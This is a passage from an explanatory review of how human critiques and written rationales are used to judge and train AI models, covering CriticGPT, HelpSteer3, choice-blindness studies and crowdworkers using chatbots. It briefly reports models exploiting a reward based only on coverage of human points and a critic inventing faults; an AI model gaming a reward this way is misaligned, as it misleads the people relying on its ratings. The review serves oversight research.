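The planted flaws are the best evidence because the people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaws themselves. The gap of 18 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so annotators with help were not just accepting whatever they saw. Help also didn't slow annotators down in an earlier trial, where they spent about 6.3 minutes per answer with or without eight model critiques.

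The drop in ratings is harder to interpret. When Saunders and colleagues collected their main data, annotators had to write a critique to rate an answer below 7. If the same rule applied in this experiment, every summary without a critique got a 7, and the summaries with critiques averaged about 4.4 without help and 4.3 with it. Nearly all of the drop would then come from annotators finding fault with more summaries, not from rating the faulty ones more harshly.

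The rule itself could also distort ratings. If an annotator senses that something is wrong with an answer but can't say what, they must either write a weak critique or give the answer full marks.

### Planting bugs to test critiques

Critiques of long or technical answers are hard to judge, because a rater who can't find a fault won't notice that the critique missed it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by planting faults in the code they used to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code.

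Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. They were also supposed to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The token counts in the paper imply about 7,300 of these descriptions, averaging 126 tokens each.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on their own description. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed anything serious, or included a trivial complaint or an invented problem. The critiques were anonymous, but contractors could presumably recognize their own words, and they usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. When testing the finished critic, McAleese and colleagues made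 sure nobody rated their own work.

Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. When they compared two critiques of code with natural bugs, and had no known bug to look for, they often disagreed about which was better. So a critique is much easier to check when the checker already knows the fault. The planted bugs were also more serious than the natural ones, which may have made the choice clearer.

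Contractors who had to find the bugs themselves did less well. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique, but CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs. On code with natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to the human ones 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people made fewer comments. Models have improved much since then, so the comparison probably understates how well a current model would do.

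### Real faults and invented ones

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include one that doesn't exist. Human critiques contained far fewer trivial or invented problems than CriticGPT's. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as complete as the originals and had fewer false claims.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by having CriticGPT write many critiques and picking the one with the highest value of

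reward-model score + k × number of comments

where a larger k favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward-model score of 1.0, and one with five comments has a score of 0.7. If k is 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, and the short critique wins. If k is 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, and the long one wins. The researchers did not know which setting would lead to the best human ratings.

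They also ran CriticGPT, without choosing among many critiques, on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24 percent of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were probably worse to begin with.

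### Comments for correcting answers

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected critiques on a larger scale, alongside the preference data with justifications. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries commented on individual answers. The instructions asked for 50 to 250 words, and the average comment was 438 characters, or roughly 70 words, so most people wrote near the minimum. Comments on code were longer (519 characters), probably because annotators could point to concrete problems in it. After filtering, the dataset had three comments on each of 81,642 answers.

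Annotators had to begin every comment by rating how helpful the answer was, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". As a result, the comments mixed justification with critique, and some named no fault. A model trained to imitate them also produced some comments without criticism. The researchers had to generate 64 comments to get 16 with usable criticism, which they selected by counting words such as "however", "lack" and "improve".

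Other annotators used the comments to correct 14,461 of the answers. At first, many of these annotators ignored the comments and instead changed whatever they thought was wrong. The researchers had some of these answers edited again, and used the bad edits to show a model what to avoid.

Wang and colleagues trained one model to comment on answers and another to correct them. Using both raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on Arena Hard, a test with difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger NVIDIA model improved only from 85.0 to 87.0.

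The researchers also trained a model to correct answers without comments, to test whether the comments mattered. With the NVIDIA model's answers, it scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for a similar model that had comments. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without comments scored higher (67.4 against 64.4). The researchers conclude that comments help only with hard tasks. That makes sense, since answers to easy prompts may need only general polishing, but both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

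People also compared the NVIDIA model's original answers with those from the full system, which generated and corrected several drafts. Of 44 usable prompts, the system's answer was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. This is encouraging, but a split of 16 to 7 could be due to chance.

### Critiques in 2026

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two answers in *EnGRICH*. They used 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 comparisons from other sources that included only the choice. The table gives two small models' average accuracy on seven tests.

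| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarded for the right choice | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Also rewarded for covering checklist points | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating the critiques helped one model and hurt the other. NVIDIA also had disappointing results from imitating justifications in 2024. The other methods had some advantage here because they used all 60,000 comparisons, while imitation used only 12,000.

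The most successful method turned the human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should cover. A second model learned to write similar checklists for comparisons without human critiques. If a critique gets m points right, leaves out u and gets e wrong, its score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets two of four checklist points right and omits the others scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it gets one of the others wrong, the score falls to 4/7, or 0.57. The formula therefore penalizes a false statement about a checklist point more than an omission. But it does not penalize an invented fault unrelated to the checklist, so it only partly discourages made-up criticism.

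It still penalizes a long list of faults more than a score based only on coverage would. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues found that models tended to exploit a reward based only on how many of the humans' points they covered.

Li and colleagues report that results improved as they increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000. Some of this gain may have come from a much larger model, which turned the critiques into checklists. With no critiques, the small models also had no checklists from the larger model. Having the larger model write checklists from the answers alone would show how much the human critiques added.

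Raw critiques often need processing. For a set of creative-writing comparisons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues had three annotators assess both texts in detail, then used a language model to merge repeated points, remove vague ones and settle contradictions. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model similarly condensed experts' comments on each answer's strengths and weaknesses into a few themes.

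Other researchers have people check critiques rather than write them. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators judged errors that language models had reported in records of AI agents at work. They saw only records with at least one reported error, because searching the rest for missed errors would have taken much longer. The data can therefore show how often a model's criticism is right, but not how many errors the model misses.

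Critiques of arguments are harder to check than critiques of programs or summaries. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the researchers rated critiques without being told who had written them, but could often tell when a language model had. Long critiques by the researchers themselves were almost always strong, while the model-written ones were disproportionately weak. The paper warns that a program could predict the ratings fairly well just by recognizing the style.

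### Whether finding a fault improves the rating

Writing a critique would probably make an annotator's rating more accurate, because finding a specific error teaches the annotator something about the answer. A direct test would have annotators rate an answer, write a critique and rate it again, while a comparison group rates it twice without writing anything. No published study appears to have done this.

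In *Digital Socrates* (2023), workers listed the flaws in an explanation and scored it before they saw a model's critique. They then rated the critique but did not score the explanation again, so there is no second score to show whether the critique changed their judgment.

The nearest evidence comes from machine translation. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, had annotators mark every error in a translation as minor or major and then score the translation from 0 to 100. They used the average scores to rank 12 translation systems and a human translator, and compared this ranking with one based on detailed error marking by experts. The two rankings agreed on about 95 percent of pairs. Scores from an earlier project, in which annotators had not marked errors, agreed less well with the expert ranking.

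This suggests that looking for errors first makes scores more accurate, but different people gave the two sets of scores. The experts' ranking was also based on marked errors, so it may favour any method that makes annotators focus on errors. A translation that reads awkwardly throughout but has no single clear mistake could be rated too highly by both the experts' ranking and such a method.

Critiques have not always helped in experiments with a clear measure of better judgment. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed the problem's tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Model-written critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the critic could not find the bugs that mattered. In an early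 trial by Saunders and colleagues, critiques written by people improved other annotators' comparisons of answers, but any benefit from model critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. Both experiments tested the effect of reading critiques, so writing one might still help the writer.

### Faults that are easy to name

Writing critiques could make ratings worse if annotators concentrate on faults that are easy to describe. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a model wrote five critiques of a summary about a politician's views on human rights, all pointing out that "principles" was misspelled as "principals". An annotator marked three of them as helpful. The critiques were correct, but they didn't address whether the summary described the politician's views accurately. The model had learned to write critiques from human examples, though those may have been less petty.

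In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from four countries highlighted and explained cultural and language errors in language models' answers, and other annotators checked each error. Some of the errors are hard to put into words. For example, one story set in Indonesia described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

Subtle errors like this made up 70 percent of the errors people found in American English answers, but only 36 percent in Bengali ones. The researchers suggest that obvious language mistakes in the Bengali answers may have distracted annotators from subtler problems. But a larger number of obvious mistakes would lower the percentage even if annotators noticed every subtle one. The final dataset contains more subtle errors for Bengali (about 620, compared with 330 for American English), although language models found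 some of them.

The translation experiment is a clearer reason not to rely on named faults alone. Kocmi and colleagues also calculated scores from the marked errors, taking off five points for a major error and one for a minor error. These scores matched the experts' ranking less well than the annotators' own overall scores did. The annotators had evidently noticed aspects of quality that they had not marked as errors, or had weighed the errors more sensibly than the formula did.

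Instructions can focus annotators on the most important errors. Under the guidelines in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), annotators had to put errors that affect the verdict first and could leave out minor ones. The researchers had tried fixed templates for critiques but dropped them because annotators found them inflexible and burdensome.

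## Whether the written reason is the real reason, and whether the annotator wrote it

An annotator can name a real fault in an answer and still have marked it down for something else, such as its length or its position on the screen. The annotator's own account is usually the only evidence of what decided the rating. Psychologists have tested such accounts by controlling what caused a choice, or by secretly switching the choice afterwards.

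### Causes that people leave out

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a shop survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

Perhaps people looked at the pairs from left to right and put off choosing until the end. If the last pair then seemed softer, "it feels softer" would be an honest report of the experience but would leave out its cause.

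In another experiment, 152 students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The two versions moved readers equally, yet 86 percent of those who read the passage said it increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted much the same effect as the first group reported. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying a general theory of what makes a story moving, which an outsider could apply just as well.

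On this account, people report a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. An annotator who rejects an answer for naming the wrong capital of France will probably say so, but one who prefers an answer because it is longer may say it was clearer.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. They also admit that their own predictions of the real effects were no more accurate than their participants' reports.

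### Defending the option they had rejected

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

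Participants objected on the spot to 46 of the 354 swaps (13 percent). They detected at most 26 percent, including swaps they only later said they had noticed. They were no worse at detecting swaps between similar faces than between dissimilar ones, and did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose.

Participants explained swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as real ones. Some reasons were based on features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face said they had liked her smile.

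Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness, and later experiments found it at varying rates. Hall (2010) swapped jams and teas and found that people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people detected no more than half. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces and 18 percent between sad ones.

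Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils during the task and asked them afterwards whether they had noticed swaps without reporting them. Participants often failed to report swaps they had noticed, and their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they objected. A wider pupil is a sign of surprise but does not prove that the person knew what had happened. Some comparisons included as few as 11 people.

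Politeness is unlikely to explain every missed swap, since Vogel found in a thesis at Lund University that people still miss false feedback when told to look for it. It hardly matters to a requester whether annotators fail to notice a swap or notice it and say nothing, because in both cases they submit a reason for a choice they did not make.

### Swapped choices between AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the same trick on preference comparisons. Fifty people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For ten pairs, a second page showed one answer and asked them to justify selecting it. Six of these pages showed the answer they had selected, and the other four showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the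 50 never objected.

One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu sorted the 200 justifications by the answer they described. Language models did the first sorting, followed by a manual check.

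| What the justification referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself (the participant objected) | 9% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer shown on the page | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly drew on the wrong answer. More than a third fitted the participant's real choice, perhaps because participants wrote from memory and barely looked at the page. Those justifications may well have given their real reasons. The vague ones, such as "Good response. I like it", fit any answer, as did the filler explanations in earlier datasets.

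Many of the choices were probably close calls. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56 percent of pairs, and guessing would give 50 percent, so they may not have cared much which answer won. Professional annotation tools also often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

Nobody swaps annotators' answers in a real project, but annotators do sometimes click the wrong one. If the next page then shows only the answer they clicked, many of them may justify it instead of going back. Showing both answers next to the text box would be an easy precaution.

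A developer might not notice the resulting errors. When Wu reversed 10 percent of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest difference in quality did far more damage than reversing them on the 30 percent with the largest. If annotators are most likely to defend a wrong click when they had little preference, their errors will fall mostly on pairs that are close in quality.

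### When giving reasons changes the judgment

In those experiments, people explained choices they had already made. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked for the reasons first. In their first study, 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams. Half wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their major. Everyone then rated the jams.

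The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which is critical of the study, reports that students' rankings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained experts when the students had not analysed their reasons, and 0.11 when they had. A second study, of 243 students choosing courses, also found that analysing reasons moved choices away from expert opinion.

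Wilson and Schooler think that writing reasons drew attention to the wrong criteria. Someone might like a jam's overall flavour but find its lumps easier to describe, and then mark it down for being lumpy. Kutlu and colleagues tried to avoid this danger by asking for whole sentences instead of keywords.

The jam result is weaker than its fame suggests. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed them up. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to show much. With only five jams, one disagreement can also change the rank correlation a lot. A student who put the experts' favourite last, but agreed with them on the order of the other four, would have a rank correlation of zero.

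Experts may also be poor judges of which jam a student likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that analysing reasons could lead people to a better-informed preference, but argue that changing preferences this way can have bad consequences.

The risk that writing reasons will distort an annotator's judgment probably depends on what they are judging. Requiring an excerpt seems to have improved judgments of web pages, where an annotator can usually point to the sentence that matters. Tone and general good sense are harder to explain, like the taste of jam. A preference comparison can depend on either kind of quality, so asking for reasons first might help an annotator catch a factual error in one pair but distort a sound impression of the next.

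### When people do know why they chose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, provide the best recent evidence that people can report their reasons accurately. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed on nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the simplest of the models that the researchers fitted, a home's value is

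value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is the home's score on a feature and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. If someone keeps taking small homes with good kitchens over large homes with bad ones, the estimated weight for kitchens will be high. Other versions of the model allowed for shortcuts, such as looking at only one feature.

Participants then reported how much they thought each feature had counted. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third, which was about choosing movies. In earlier research the correlation was typically between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

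If Nisbett and Wilson were right about these choices, an outsider should have done as well as the participant. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy. The outsiders' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. The participants evidently knew something about their choices that outsiders did not learn from seeing them.

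Participants could acquire this knowledge fairly easily because the features were already in a list, and about half of the people choosing homes used only one of them. The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. An annotator who compares two long answers has to work out which features matter, and must explain a single choice rather than sum up a hundred. Still, requesters could easily tell annotators beforehand to pay attention to how they choose.

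### Supporting a label without having caused it

A rationale supports a label if it is true and gives someone a good reason to choose that label. It reports the cause if it names what actually led the annotator to choose it. Suppose an annotator prefers the second of two answers because it is longer, and then notices while writing the rationale that the first answer has a wrong date. "The first answer gets the date wrong" supports the label but doesn't report the cause, because the annotator had already chosen the second answer for its length. That length may be no reason to think the answer is better.

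For many purposes, a rationale only has to support the label. If it points out a wrong date in the answer, a second worker can use that to review the label, and a developer can use it to correct the answer or write a checklist for a reward model, no matter how the first worker found the error.

The real reason for a judgment matters when the requester wants to learn about the annotators. If the people who rated police officers' respectfulness only gave respectable-sounding reasons for a general impression, the researchers learned what people consider a good reason, which may differ from what influenced the ratings. The real reason also matters for predicting new judgments, because an annotator who writes about accuracy but responds to length will keep choosing long answers, including inaccurate ones.

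### Testing whether a rationale supports its label

One test is to show other people only the rationale and ask which label it supports. Researchers first have to remove any statement of the verdict, such as the opening sentence NVIDIA required in its 2025 justifications, or readers can just copy the answer. The wording can also reveal the label, as it did in e-SNLI.

A false rationale can pass a test of whether readers can guess the annotator's judgment from it. Anyone who reads "the first answer gets the date wrong" will guess that the annotator preferred the second, whether or not the date is wrong. Someone therefore also has to check the claim against the item.

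A stricter test measures whether the rationale helps people judge correctly. One group sees only the item, another also sees the rationale, and the researchers compare both groups' labels with the gold label. They should include rationales written to defend wrong labels. If those persuade readers just as well, a convincing rationale is no evidence that its label is right. Parrish and colleagues' experiments with story questions came close to this design, and the written arguments did not help readers answer correctly.

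### Testing whether it reports the cause

To test a cause, researchers have to change it, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they cut the passage about the crib. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer an answer with citations, and most of them give the citations as their reason. Researchers can remove the citations and randomly assign new annotators to the original pair or the altered one. If the share stays at 70 percent, the citations did not decide the choice for most people. Detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent would take about 350 judgments of each version. Removing citations also shortens the answer, so a careful experiment would include a third version that keeps the citations but cuts the same amount of text elsewhere.

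The same method can find causes that no annotator mentions. For example, showing each pair in both orders would reveal any preference for the answer on the right.

These experiments show what influences a group, but not why one annotator chose one label. To study individuals, researchers could use the method that Morris and colleagues used for homes. They would score a few hundred pairs of answers on features such as accuracy and length, estimate from an annotator's choices how much each feature counted, and compare those weights with the reasons the annotator gave. An annotator who cites accuracy in most justifications, but nearly always picks the longer of two accurate answers, is leaving out part of the reason for their choices.

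Asking for evidence before the label tests whether looking for evidence can change the judgment. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to give only a label, a label followed by evidence, or evidence followed by a label. If accuracy is highest in the last group, the search for evidence probably improved their judgments. But even annotators who are asked for evidence first can make up their minds in the first few seconds and then look for passages that support their decision.

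### Rationales that a chatbot wrote

Now that chatbots are widely available, a requester cannot assume that an annotator wrote the rationale. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

In a follow-up the same year, Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at around 30 percent when workers had no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use them, and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. Both estimates are now old and come from summarizing tasks, which suit chatbots especially well, so the current rate for written rationales could be quite different.

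Chatbots undermine the argument that faking a rationale takes about as much work as judging honestly. A careless worker used to have to read at least part of the answers to invent a specific reason for a random choice. Now the worker can click at random, paste both answers into a chatbot and ask why the chosen one is better. Zuo and colleagues found that models have little trouble writing rationales for arbitrary labels on sentence pairs.

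Most of the checks that earlier projects used would not catch rationales written by a chatbot. A chatbot can easily reach a minimum length, reuse highlighted words, avoid stock phrases and copy an excerpt from the page. MicroTalk's screen for workers who write long words and sentences might even favour people who use chatbots.

Some workers may let the chatbot choose the label as well. The labels could then be quite accurate, but the annotators' opinions would no longer be independent. If between 33 and 46 percent of workers did this, chatbot users would cast at least three of five votes on about 20 to 43 percent of items. Workers using the same model would tend to agree with each other, so kappa could rise even though the data contained less human judgment.

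Other workers judge honestly and use a chatbot only to tidy their English. Their reasons are still their own, but a detector of machine-written text can't distinguish them from someone who clicked at random and had a chatbot write the reason. Removing everyone it flags could exclude careful annotators who write in a second language.

NVIDIA banned chatbots in its 2025 guidelines, and Wu disabled copying and pasting. Neither measure stops someone from retyping text from a phone, although retyping takes some of the effort that pasting would save. Requesters can also test the labels directly by mixing in pairs with one deliberately worse answer. This catches workers who choose at random, however good their explanations are, but not those who let a capable chatbot choose.

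If a rationale only has to support the label, a requester might not need a person to write it. In *RationalRewards*, for example, model-written explanations were useful for training. The requester can openly use a model, which is cheaper than paying human rates for text that may come from a model anyway.

### Reading a suggested reason before judging

An annotator who asks a chatbot for reasons before choosing may also end up with a different opinion. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how model-written arguments affect judgments of common sense. They took 100 questions from two tests, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, with one right and one wrong answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against every answer. People read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible each answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

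One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom". The argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms and so lack full privacy there. That is true of some people, but a bedroom is still a plausible answer.

The table shows how far the average ratings moved from those of people who had seen no argument. The first figure in each cell is for Social IQa and the second for CommonsenseQA.

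| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

When people saw no arguments, they rated right answers 1.8 to 1.9 points above wrong ones. When they saw an argument for each answer, the gap shrank to about one point, and it was also smaller in the other two conditions. Even arguments for right answers lowered the ratings of those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious.

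The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may explain some of the shift, but they cannot easily explain why ratings of wrong answers rose by about half a point with arguments in favour and fell by about as much with arguments against.

By contrast, model-written critiques helped the annotators in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, who could check each critique against the text. People judging a commonsense answer could check the arguments only against their own sense of what is likely, which the arguments had just influenced. An annotation tool that suggests reasons could limit this influence by showing its suggestion only after the annotator has recorded their own label and reason.
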